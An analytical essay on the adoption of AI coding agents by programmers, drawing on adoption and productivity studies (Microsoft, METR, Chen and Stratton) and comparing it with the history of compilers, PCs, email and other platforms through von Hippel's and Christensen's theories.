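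Suppose a website charges some customers twice. A programmer using the original Copilot would find the faulty file, work out the cause and start typing a correction, which Copilot might complete. A programmer using a coding agent can describe the problem instead. The agent searches the project's files, edits the ones that seem responsible, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The programmer then checks the result.

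Anthropic introduced one such agent, Claude Code, on 24 February 2025. OpenAI followed within months with its own agent, reusing the name Codex. Both companies offered their agents on the command line, a text interface that many expert users still used. The command line suits language models because its commands and the computer's replies are both text, but it also made the agents harder to try for people unfamiliar with it.

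Programmers' use of AI was already growing quickly. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of surveyed developers used AI tools in 2023, 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. These figures include chatbots and simple code suggestions as well as agents. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 47 per cent of all respondents used AI daily in 2025, which works out at 60 per cent of those who used it at all. The 73 per cent in 2026 covers only users of coding tools, so part of the increase may come from the change in definition.

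### Willison's three turning points

Many developers say that coding agents became reliable in November 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, calls this one of three turning points in a year (*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, 2026). Before then, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 24 November 2025, and it solved most of his everyday coding problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models similarly improved Codex that month.

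Willison and many other developers experimented with the agents over the December holidays, and by January they were ready to use them at work. This resembles Dixon's idea that technical people's hobbies become other people's work ten years later, except that here the change took a few weeks and involved the same people.

Willison dates the next change to June and July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Given a goal and suitable tools, the model kept trying until it found a way to succeed. When he asked it to fix a display fault in a web browser, for example, it built its own tools to take screenshots and record what the browser was doing.

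The last change came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and making games. In August, the games Willison asked AI to build were dull, and in September he reassured an audience that people still had a role in making games fun. He then told Claude Opus 5.5 that a strategy game it had made wasn't fun enough. The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result "deeply entertaining".

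These are one enthusiast's impressions, but other programmers give the same date for the first change. *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, is by a programmer of almost four decades who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025. Willison also links to a long account by Max Woolf, which is better evidence because Woolf called himself a sceptic before he tried coding agents. Still, Willison was collecting posts about a change in November, and programmers who noticed no change had little reason to write one.

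### Karpathy on two groups talking past each other

People who didn't write software often saw no such change. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy tried to explain why in a post on X, replying to someone who wrote that people's awe of AI depends on how much they use it to code.

Karpathy described two groups of people, one more impressed by AI than the other. Many in the less impressed group had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year and remembered its mistakes. They also shared videos of its voice mode failing at simple questions. The more impressed group paid for the latest agents, sometimes $200 a month, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had watched an agent finish work they would have expected to take days or weeks. Karpathy thought both groups were right about what they had seen.

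He begins his explanation with free and outdated models, which don't show what the newest agents can do. A year earlier he had warned that paying more might one day buy a much better model. By 2026 he thought the gap between free and paid AI was large enough to distort public opinion.

Paying for a better model would not settle the disagreement, though, because progress had been fastest in technical work. Karpathy attributed this partly to verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically. A company can have a model attempt a programming problem many times, run tests on each attempt, and train the model to do more of what worked. This method, a form of reinforcement learning, is much harder to apply to a letter of condolence, because no test can measure how tactful the letter is.

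His other reason was that businesses pay well for AI that can program, so AI companies assign more of their staff to improving it. People who mostly ask for advice or help with writing therefore saw less improvement, even if they paid for the best model.

Later evidence gives this explanation mixed support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. That fits Karpathy's view that success in programming doesn't carry over to everything else. But Willison thought models had also improved at making fun games, even though no automatic test can tell whether a game is fun. If he is right, the advantage of verifiable tasks may be shrinking.

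Karpathy's explanation also depends on programmers correctly judging how much agents help them. Researchers can check this by measuring what programmers produce, as well as who uses the tools.

### Who tried a coding agent at Microsoft

Three Microsoft researchers studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers to learn who tried Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot, and who kept using it. Their paper, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), covers 5 January to 29 April 2026. Most earlier research had relied on surveys or on traces that AI tools leave in public code. This study used Microsoft's records, which included everyone who could have used the tool, even those who never did.

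The researchers counted an engineer as staying with Copilot CLI if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. They also looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before someone merges them into the shared code.

| Characteristic of the engineer | Change in odds of trying the tool | Change in odds of staying with it |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same senior manager used it | +216% | +66% |
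| Used Copilot in an editor on 60 or more days in the previous three months | +83% | −12% to −15% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| At least a quarter of regular code-review partners used it | +54% | Similar rise |
| Created two or more pull requests a week | +34% | +31% |
| One grade above mid-level | +22% | About zero |

Each row compares these engineers with a reference group, such as engineers with no recent users among the same colleagues. The "senior manager" is the manager's manager. A 216 per cent increase in odds means a little over three times the odds, which isn't quite the same as three times the probability. If an engineer with no colleagues who had recently used the tool had a 2 per cent chance of trying it in a given week, an otherwise similar engineer with many would have about a 6 per cent chance.

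Professional programmers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI when their colleagues already had, even though they could easily have judged the tool for themselves. Colleagues' use was the strongest predictor of who tried it, similar to the influence of neighbours on the Iowa farmers.

But the researchers can't separate influence from similarity. Engineers who work together often do similar work, so a tool that suits one of them may suit the rest. Engineers may also take a manager's use of the tool as an instruction to use it. The researchers compared engineers within the same division and week, which rules out some explanations, such as a division-wide announcement, but not these two.

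Seniority mattered less. The two most junior grades had odds 13 or 14 per cent lower than mid-level engineers, and managers were no different from mid-level engineers. One engineer suggested in a staff survey that agents suit experienced developers, who can divide a job into small parts and check the results. Years at the company made almost no difference, though people in their first year had slightly higher odds.

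Engineers who already used Copilot in their editors were more likely to try the new tool and less likely to stay with it. They were probably more open to AI but also had a familiar alternative to return to. Counting only first tries would have overestimated how many of these engineers would become regular users.

The researchers excluded anyone who had tried Copilot CLI before 5 January, anyone with access to Claude Code, and two large divisions where it had been widely distributed. Because the earliest enthusiasts are missing, the results are better evidence of how a coding agent spread from its first users to other engineers than of who those first users were.

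### How much more code they merged

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also estimated how the agents affected output, this time including Claude Code. For active engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 to 11 January, they predicted how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without it. They based this on more than a year of earlier records and on engineers who never used either agent.

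The agent users merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5 to 33.7 per cent. The increase was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that the tool's benefits to open-source projects faded within three months.

People who choose to adopt a tool may have been about to produce more anyway. Repeating the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025 showed no increase, which makes that explanation less likely. Engineers also merged 15 per cent more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50 per cent more in weeks when they used it on five or more days. But an engineer might use an agent more in a week full of easy programming and less in a week full of meetings, so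 these larger figures probably overstate the effect.

Among engineers who used only one tool, output was 25 per cent higher in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11 per cent higher in weeks when they used Claude Code. This is surprising, since outside comparisons generally favoured Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft's own systems better.

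All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. They acknowledge that this may have influenced their questions and interpretation. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft told most of its Claude Code users that they would lose their licences and should move to Copilot CLI. None of this makes the figures wrong, but researchers outside the company should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

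### Early adopters at a company with a target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used similar records from a smaller company and covered early adopters in more detail. It followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month.

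Before they used AI, early adopters at this company already had output nearly two standard deviations above that of other developers, which in a bell curve would put them in roughly the top 3 per cent. To avoid attributing this existing difference to the tools, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, rather than comparing adopters with non-adopters. They also allowed for changes in output among developers whose AI use stayed the same.

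Developers' output hardly changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept rising with experience. The company had nearly doubled its output by April 2026, ten months after setting the target. Developers of every grade gained about equally, but the gains were mostly in newer projects, with almost none in the oldest.

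The company was unusually supportive of AI and did not limit how much its developers could use it. The researchers therefore treat its results as closer to the most a company could expect than to an average.

### Feeling faster and being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on whether AI made experienced programmers faster. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one.

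Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

Recordings of the programmers' screens help to explain the delay. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge that the programmers had built up over years. Because they already knew where everything was, these programmers had the least to gain from help.

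The mistaken estimates matter more here than the slowdown, because enthusiasm for a new tool often rests on such estimates. Some programmers said AI made the work less tiring, which could be a good reason to prefer it even if it isn't faster. A task that takes less effort may also feel shorter.

The finding that AI slowed programmers down is out of date. The programmers mostly used Cursor with models from before the change of November 2025, only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, and the plausible slowdown ranged from 2 to 39 per cent. The researchers warned that AI might already speed up work on smaller or less familiar projects. A study by He and colleagues found that gains barely appeared in old projects, which is consistent with this.

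METR (2026) began a follow-up experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the earlier experiment finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 new participants finished 4 per cent faster. Both results are compatible with no effect. For the returning programmers, the plausible range was from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more.

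METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, even though METR offered $50 an hour for tasks of their own choice. The original experiment paid $150 an hour, so the lower pay may have contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said that going back to working without it was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

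Withholding tasks can hide a large benefit. A programmer might have nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32 per cent, but if the programmer withheld the tenth task, the experiment would show no saving. METR concluded that AI probably sped these programmers up by early 2026, and by more than the results suggest, but it couldn't tell by how much.

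The most enthusiastic users stayed away, so selection bias made the tools look worse than they are, whereas it usually makes a new technology look better. Their refusal is good evidence that they valued the tools, but the earlier experiment is a reason to doubt their estimates of the time saved.

One way around the problem is to let everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were given the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is evidence of rapid improvement within 2026, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. The results are also easy to check by timing the program, so AI may help less with other research.

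### Code review as a bottleneck

Writing code is only part of producing software, which also involves deciding what to build and checking, testing and releasing the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies how far AI sped up the whole process. It uses records from 718 firms, covering about 300 million events such as code changes, assigned tasks and calendar meetings between January 2021 and March 2026. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the paper could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not.

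| Measure | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | No clear change | No clear change |

Assistants, such as the original Copilot, had only small effects on code, and of these only the rise in saved changes was statistically significant. Agents had a much larger effect, but the additional code didn't lead to a clear rise in completed work. The results for agents allow for a modest increase, but rule out one of more than 12 per cent. Bigger tasks might have hidden an improvement, but there was no sign that tasks had grown.

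Chen and Stratton trace the problem to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. If a team's programmers go from 20 changes a week to 25, but its reviewers can still check only 20, the team finishes no more software than before and five more changes join the queue every week.

Their 23 per cent increase in pull requests is close to the 24 per cent at Microsoft. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted only changes that coworkers had approved and merged, so slow reviews couldn't have held those changes up for long. But a useful feature may need several merged changes, and some features never reach customers, so the Microsoft figures can't show whether the company produced more finished software.

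He and colleagues describe how one company kept up with reviewing its code changes. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, automated tools began to review more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The number of changes that developers later had to undo or fix stayed flat, so quality did not visibly suffer. Less careful review could still cause problems that take years to appear, for instance if fewer people understand how the code works.

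Even the makers of coding agents are slowed down by work other than writing code. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* quotes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, who said that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, but checking, code review and security did. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises research with a similar result. Developers wrote far more code with AI, but the amount of software they released rose much less. The researchers expect better AI to take over some of the slower steps.

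This could happen soon. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, before Fable 5 existed and four months after many programmers say agents became reliable. Companies also need time to reorganise. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

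### Developers who distrust AI and use it anyway

Developers became less positive about AI as more of them used it. More than 70 per cent of those in Stack Overflow's survey viewed AI tools favourably in 2023 and 2024, but only 60 per cent did in 2025. In 2026 the share was 62 per cent overall and 71 per cent among daily users. The survey may miss the most committed AI users, because it attracts people who still visit Stack Overflow, and many developers now take simple questions to AI instead.

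Fewer developers trust AI tools than use them. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 46 per cent of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it. It also cites another Stack Overflow summary that puts trust at 29 per cent. Two-thirds complained of answers that were almost right. Such answers can hide faults that take hours to find, whereas a programmer can spot an obviously wrong answer in a few seconds.

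Experienced developers were the most doubtful, and a fifth of them highly distrusted AI. Yet senior engineers in the Microsoft study were slightly more likely to try Copilot CLI. These findings are compatible because someone who expects mistakes and knows how to find them can use an unreliable tool more safely than a beginner who trusts its output.

Developers also seem cautious in how they use AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67 per cent of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, and 61 per cent used it to find and fix bugs. Only 20 per cent used it to release, run or repair systems that customers depend on, where a mistake could do immediate damage.

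Some developers use AI because their employers expect it. He and colleagues cite Shopify, an online shopping company that called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. At Meta, an employee made a dashboard that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report that the highest-ranked person averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million.

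A ranking like that rewards people for running an agent even if the result is useless. Like the white shirts in Rogers's example, agent use under such a ranking is weak evidence of what people would choose for themselves. The programmers who turned down METR's money are stronger evidence, because nobody had ordered them to use AI.

Other developers object to what AI does to the work. In *Grief and the AI Split* (2026), Les Orchard, a programmer with more than 40 years' experience, describes a split between "craft-lovers", who enjoy writing code, and "make-it-go people", who mainly want the finished program. Before AI, both groups wrote code by hand with the same tools, so the difference was invisible. Now programmers can direct an agent or insist on writing the code themselves, and their choice shows what they liked about the job.

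The craft-lovers resemble the "priesthood" that Backus complained about in the 1950s, but Orchard is more sympathetic to them than Backus was. A person can lose something they enjoyed even if the new method is better for their employer. Orchard's own grief has more to do with changes to the web and to programming careers than with writing code, according to daily.dev's *Grief and the AI Split*. His division is a personal observation, and he doesn't count how many developers are on each side.

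Resistance is especially strong among independent game developers, where Willison describes a "full-blown culture war" over AI-assisted programming. More generally, a third of respondents to the 2026 survey said they weren't happy at work, and only 22 per cent said they were (Stack Overflow (2026)). The survey doesn't show that AI is the cause, as developers have also faced layoffs and a weak job market. But *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley (2026)) reported that developers increasingly distrust how AI may affect their jobs. A developer with that worry may use a coding agent every day to keep up with colleagues, and the company's usage records wouldn't distinguish them from an enthusiast.

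## Why experts come first, and how the cases differ

Like the early users of older platforms, programmers have several reasons for using coding agents. Comparing the cases helps show which reasons mattered in most of them.

The table counts the years from when experts first used a platform until about half of the relevant population used it. The dates for graphical interfaces come from *Models of Software Acceptance*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Richard Gabriel. The slides date the first window systems to about 1975 and their general acceptance to about 1995.

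| Platform | First users | Did experts in the old platform resist? | What brought in other people | Years to majority use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | Programmers, 1952 | Many did, until compiled programs ran fast | Lower costs, and formulas that engineers could write | 6 (sites with an IBM 704) |
| Personal computers | Electronics hobbyists, 1975 | Some mainframe managers did | Spreadsheets, the IBM PC and later the internet | 25 (US households) |
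| Network email | ARPANET researchers, 1971 | No sign of it | Home computers and commercial internet access | About 29 (US adults online) |
| The web | Physicists, 1991 | No sign of it | Easier browsers and commercial internet access | About 9 (US adults online) |
| Graphical interfaces | Xerox researchers, mid-1970s | Divided | Cheaper memory, and Windows on existing PCs | About 20 |
| Smartphones | Professionals with BlackBerrys, early 2000s | Some did, over the missing keyboard | Touchscreens and app stores | About 10 (US adults) |
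| Linux on desktops | Programmers, 1991 | Unclear | Very little so far | None after 35 |
| Cryptocurrency | Programmers, 2009 | Unclear | Hope of rising prices | None after nearly 18 |
| Virtual reality headsets | Developers and hobbyists, 2012 | Unclear | Games and cheaper headsets | None after 14 |
| Smart glasses | Developers, 2013 | Unclear | Ordinary-looking frames and lower prices | None after 13 |
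| AI chatbots | Programmers with access to GPT-3, 2020 | Unclear | A free web page and models that followed instructions | About 6 (US adults) |
| Coding agents | Professional programmers, 2025 | Some do | Colleagues and employers | None yet, after less than 2 |

The last column mixes very different populations. The potential adopters of FORTRAN were about 60 computer sites that already employed programmers, while those of home computers were tens of millions of households. The figures also depend on the starting date. Counting from FORTRAN's release instead of Hopper's first compiler shortens the time from six years to one. Gabriel estimates that a technology usually takes 10 to 25 years to get from the laboratory to general acceptance, but by his own dates the video recorder took about 31.

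Clear resistance from experts appears only in the cases where the platform spread or programmers are adopting it now. Experts may have little reason to resist a platform that replaces nobody's skills. People may also collect old objections mainly when the objectors turned out to be wrong.

Experts came first in every case in the table, but this isn't inevitable. France's Minitel and Dartmouth's time-sharing system reached people without technical training from the start.

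### Working with unfinished tools

The simplest explanation for why experts come first is that early products are too difficult for anyone else. This fits the Altair, early email and GPT-3, which needed carefully written prompts. ChatGPT also supports it, because the public adopted the software soon after it became easy to use.

Differences in skill explain why other people stay away better than they explain why experts adopt. Skill makes it easier to try something new, but a person still has to want what it does. Programmers in the early 1950s were able to use slow compilers, but most saw no reason to. Mainframe managers, too, could have learned CP/M.

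### Early or cheap access

In several cases, whoever paid for or controlled access to the technology partly determined who used it first. ARPA paid for its researchers' network, Xerox paid for the Alto, and employers often paid for BlackBerrys. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3, and Google first sold its glasses to developers and contest winners.

Access can even replace skill, as it did for many of the students whose universities put them online in the mid-1990s.

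But access doesn't explain why experts were the first to adopt the Altair, Linux and Bitcoin. Anyone with $400 could order an Altair, and anyone with a suitable computer could install Linux or run the Bitcoin software for free.

### Enjoying the technology

For many of them the reason was pleasure, as it also was for many of the people who backed Oculus.

Enjoyment was a strong motive for adopting several of the platforms that never reached a majority. This makes sense because a hobbyist who enjoys fixing a machine gets something from it even if it does nothing useful, while most people don't. The companies that adopted FORTRAN mainly wanted to save money, and enjoyment mattered much less to them.

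It can also make experts hold back. Mansfield disliked the Macintosh because it took the programming out of computing, and Orchard's "craft-lovers" object to coding agents for much the same reason.

### Seeing where the technology is heading

Experts have a mixed record as forecasters, and were better at judging what a technology would be able to do than at guessing who would want it. The Xerox researchers were right that computers would become graphical, networked and personal. But the ARPANET's builders expected people to use it mainly for distant computers and files, Homebrew's leader backed the wrong kind of expansion slot, and the computing insiders who saw VisiCalc before its release mostly suggested low prices.

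Gandal and colleagues' model showed that technical users can have good reason to buy early without knowing which system will win, so foresight also isn't needed to explain why they come first.

Even the Xerox researchers succeeded in large part because they were already using a computer that most people wouldn't be able to afford for another decade, so they could learn from experience what it was good for.

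### Checking the output

A programmer could test a compiler by timing its programs against handwritten ones, and can test an agent's code by running it. Being able to check the output makes an unreliable tool much less risky. This probably partly explains why developers mostly use AI to write code in areas they already know, and seldom use it to run systems that customers depend on.

The people who can check the output aren't always computer experts. An accountant could check VisiCalc with a calculator, and a public relations specialist can read a press release and tell whether it is good. That may be one reason AI is so common in public relations.

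This explanation hardly applies to the Altair, email or headsets, which don't produce answers that could be wrong in the same way. People also don't always insist on being able to check an answer, since many ask chatbots for advice on subjects they know little about.

### Building what they need themselves

Evans argues that people who build a technology first find uses for it in their own work. Kildall wrote CP/M because he needed to move files to a disk, and Vittal added a reply command because answering email was tedious. The makers of coding agents are programmers too. Open-source software, whose code anyone can change, often starts the same way. *Usability and Open Source Software* (Nichols and Twidale, 2002) cites research that traces almost all of its best-known successes to someone with a technical need that existing software didn't meet.

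Some products don't fit this pattern. Apple designed the Vision Pro for consumers, and Bricklin wrote VisiCalc for business calculations, although he was a business student and had seen the problem in class.

A more serious difficulty is that Kildall and Vittal both had an unusual need and the skill to act on it, so their stories can't show which mattered more. Von Hippel's research on lead users gets closer to an answer.

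### The test with circuit-board designers

Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, tried to find lead users systematically and to learn whether other people wanted the same things as those users. They studied software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect a device's electronic components.

They first asked expert engineers which trend mattered most, and settled on density. Packing more components onto a board makes a product smaller, faster and cheaper. They then surveyed firms that used such software, and 136 of about 178 people replied. To measure how dense a firm's boards were, they asked how many layers the boards had, how narrow the printed lines were, and whether the firm used components small enough to mount on the surface. To measure how much the firm stood to gain from better software, they asked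 how satisfied it was with products on the market, when it had started using such software, how innovative it considered itself, and whether it had built its own system.

Of the firms, 23 per cent had built their own software, although suppliers had told the researchers that few customers would, because it was expensive and difficult. One firm had spent more than 25 person-years on it.

A statistical method called cluster analysis then sorted the respondents into two groups with similar answers. These are some of the differences:

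| | Lead users (38) | Other users (98) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layers in a board | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average line width, in thousandths of an inch | 11 | 15 |
| Used surface-mounted components | 87% | 56% |
| Had built their own system | 87% | 1% |
| Average year of first using such software | 1973 | 1980 |

The contrast between 87 and 1 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because firms were grouped partly by their answers to that question. A more informative result is that firms with the densest boards tended to have built their own software and to be less satisfied with what they could buy. But the two groups accounted for only 24 per cent of the variation in the answers, so many firms must have been in between.

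Urban and von Hippel next invited experts from five lead-user firms to design the best system that current technology allowed. To keep the design realistic, they accepted only features that at least one of the five firms had already put into practice. They sent users in both groups a one-page description of the design, along with descriptions of the best system on sale and a special system for curved boards. They expected few people to need the curved-board system, and included it to identify respondents who would praise anything new. Respondents rated these three systems and the one they already had.

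| First choice | All respondents | Lead users | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead users' concept | 78.6% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
| Their current system | 9.8% | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Best system on sale | 4.9% | 0% | 2.8% |
| System for curved boards | 6.5% | 0% | 5.6% |

Ordinary users clearly preferred the lead users' concept, and respondents overall preferred it to the best system on sale even at twice the price. The overall figure is lower than either group's, so the three columns can't cover exactly the same people. Only 17 lead users and 43 others took part in this comparison.

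The result gives some support to the idea that lead users' needs become general, but it has limits. People judged a description of the concept, so bugs and awkward menus couldn't affect their opinion. The researchers didn't ask ordinary users to design a rival concept, and a group of them might have done as well. The ordinary users were also professionals who designed circuit boards. The test shows that one group of specialists can anticipate what other specialists want, but anticipating what the public wants is a much bigger step.

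### Need and skill

All the firms in the test designed circuit boards professionally, so general expertise doesn't explain why some were ahead. The lead users made denser boards, so they reached the limits of commercial software sooner. This suggests need matters a great deal. But building a system also takes programmers and money, and the researchers didn't measure those separately.

A later study, *Finding commercially attractive user innovations* (Franke, von Hippel and Schreier, 2005), did measure skill, in a survey of 456 kite surfers. About 31 per cent said they had thought of an improvement to the equipment. Six people who worked with kite equipment rated the ideas, and the researchers kept 88 that were described clearly enough.

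Surfers who had more technical expertise, meaning the ability to modify equipment, or who expected to benefit more from an idea were more likely to have come up with one. Expected benefit made no difference to an idea's appeal, and technical expertise had a weak effect at most. Ideas had more appeal when they came from surfers who were ahead of the sport's main trend towards higher, longer and more difficult jumps, or who could get help from other surfers.

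Franke and colleagues measured being "ahead of the trend" by how well people could jump, so here it is itself a kind of skill, in using the equipment rather than changing it. The six judges also often disagreed about which ideas were outstanding, and they were guessing what customers would buy. The distinction between being ahead of the trend and having the technical skill to change things is still useful. Vittal's programming skill let him write a mail program, but other people wanted it because they came to have as much email as he did. Linux enthusiasts were also skilled, but most PC owners never developed a need to rearrange their operating system.

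*Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) describes a survey of 102 Australian libraries with computerised catalogues, 26 per cent of which had modified the system well beyond the settings its maker provided. Those libraries had more advanced needs than the others, more to gain and better technical skills. Nine of them had added or customised a web interface.

### Christensen's rival account

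Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed almost the opposite starting point. In his theory of disruptive innovation, established companies keep improving their products for their most demanding customers, who pay the most. This leaves room for a newcomer with a product that is worse by the usual standards but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. The newcomer improves it until mainstream customers switch, and by then the established company may be unable to catch up.

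Christensen developed the idea of disruptive innovation from the history of disk drives. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) reports that established makers usually led when a new drive held more data, which their customers wanted. Newcomers led when a drive held less data but was smaller and lighter.

The newcomer can start at the bottom of an existing market, among customers who don't need all the performance they are paying for, or in a new market, among people who weren't customers before. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, give personal photocopiers as an example of a new market. Xerox sold large, expensive machines to corporations, while school librarians made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s, other companies began selling small copiers that people like the librarians could afford, and these companies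 gradually took a large part of Xerox's market.

A company that followed this theory would look for different people from the ones von Hippel recommends. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth* advises companies to look first for people who find existing products too expensive or too complicated to use, few of whom would build their own circuit-design software.

The theory has done poorly in an outside test. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports interviews with experts on 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor used as examples. The researchers asked whether established companies were steadily improving their products, whether those products exceeded customers' needs, whether the companies could have responded, and whether they then struggled. Only seven cases, or 9 per cent, met all four conditions. In 78 per cent of cases,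 the experts thought the products had not exceeded customers' needs.

This weakens the explanation of why established companies fail more than it weakens the claim that a newcomer's first customers are undemanding or had nothing before, because none of the four elements covered that claim. Christensen's defenders can also point out that the experts may have misjudged some cases. But Christensen and colleagues make their theory hard to test when they write that some disruptive paths fail and that these failures aren't evidence against it.

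### Which account fits which platform

The two accounts overlap in the case of the personal computer, which Christensen treats as a new market because the first buyers had no computer of their own. That is true of the Altair's buyers, who were also undemanding about memory, accepting just 256 bytes. But the Altair was far harder to use than a terminal connected to a time-sharing system. Its buyers fit both accounts because they had little computing power but a lot of technical skill.

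Christensen's account fits the next stage better. *How open is open enough?* (2003) notes that mass-market PCs attracted many people who couldn't write their own software, which drove the shift to ready-made programs. The Macintosh also suited beginners, while experienced users complained about it. However, it wasn't cheap, at about $2,500.

Christensen and colleagues divide the iPhone's history into two stages. It was first a better smartphone for people who already wanted one, and later a rival to the laptop as a way to get online. Many people in poorer households have a smartphone but no home broadband, which is consistent with the second stage.

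Chatbots may be the best example. Karpathy argues that passable help is worth most to people who have no specialists of their own, which is very close to Christensen's point.

Experts' need for the new tool better explains why they came first to compilers, email, the web and coding agents. FORTRAN had to satisfy very demanding customers from the start, because they compared it with their own handwritten programs. The first users of SPIRES on the web were physicists who already searched for papers, and the first buyers of coding agents already wrote code.

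Desktop Linux doesn't fit neatly with Christensen's theory. Linux was free, and Windows did more than many people needed, so Linux should have had a good chance at the bottom of the market. But it was no simpler than Windows, and it couldn't run the programs people wanted. Cryptocurrency found some users without bank accounts, but that small market hasn't led to a large one.

On the whole, von Hippel's account better explains who uses a computing platform first, and Christensen's better explains who joins later. The change from one group to the other usually depends on something the first group doesn't control. Gabriel calls it a change in the environment, which turns a nice-to-have product into a must-have. For spreadsheets, he lists affordable computers from a respected maker and office workers who had become used to computers at home or at school.

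### Software, teaching and defaults

Expert users still affect what later users get, most directly by writing software that the maker hasn't supplied, as Homebrew's members did for the Altair. Manufacturers don't always learn much from what these users build. Von Hippel reports that managers at two suppliers of library catalogues judged 25 of 39 modifications made by libraries to be of at least medium commercial importance, but said they had learned something new from only 10 to 20 per cent, because they generally knew about the need already. A company may know what its most advanced customers want and still wait until enough other customers want it too.

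Experts also teach beginners. Goolsbee and Klenow found that the influence of experienced computer owners didn't depend on any particular type of software but was closely tied to email and the internet. An experienced friend could help a beginner get connected and was also someone to write to.

Third, expert users influence defaults, the choices that stay in place unless someone changes them. Some defaults, such as Tomlinson's @ sign and the Altair's open slots, were harmless or useful to later users, but email did not verify the sender's address, which caused them trouble.

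### How experts can keep a product difficult

Experts often overestimate what other people know, and warning them about it doesn't reliably help. Nichols and Twidale give examples from open-source software. One system showed no message when a command succeeded, which is normal for people who type commands all day but confused other users. Another used "man", the Unix abbreviation for "manual", in its help menu.

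They also describe incentives that keep software this way. Volunteers choose their own tasks, and they earn more respect from other programmers for a clever new function than for a clearer menu. Functions are also easier to divide among volunteers, because one person can add a function without changing the rest of the program, while making a program consistent may mean changing every screen. Some experts take pride in having mastered a difficult product, which gives them even less reason to simplify it.

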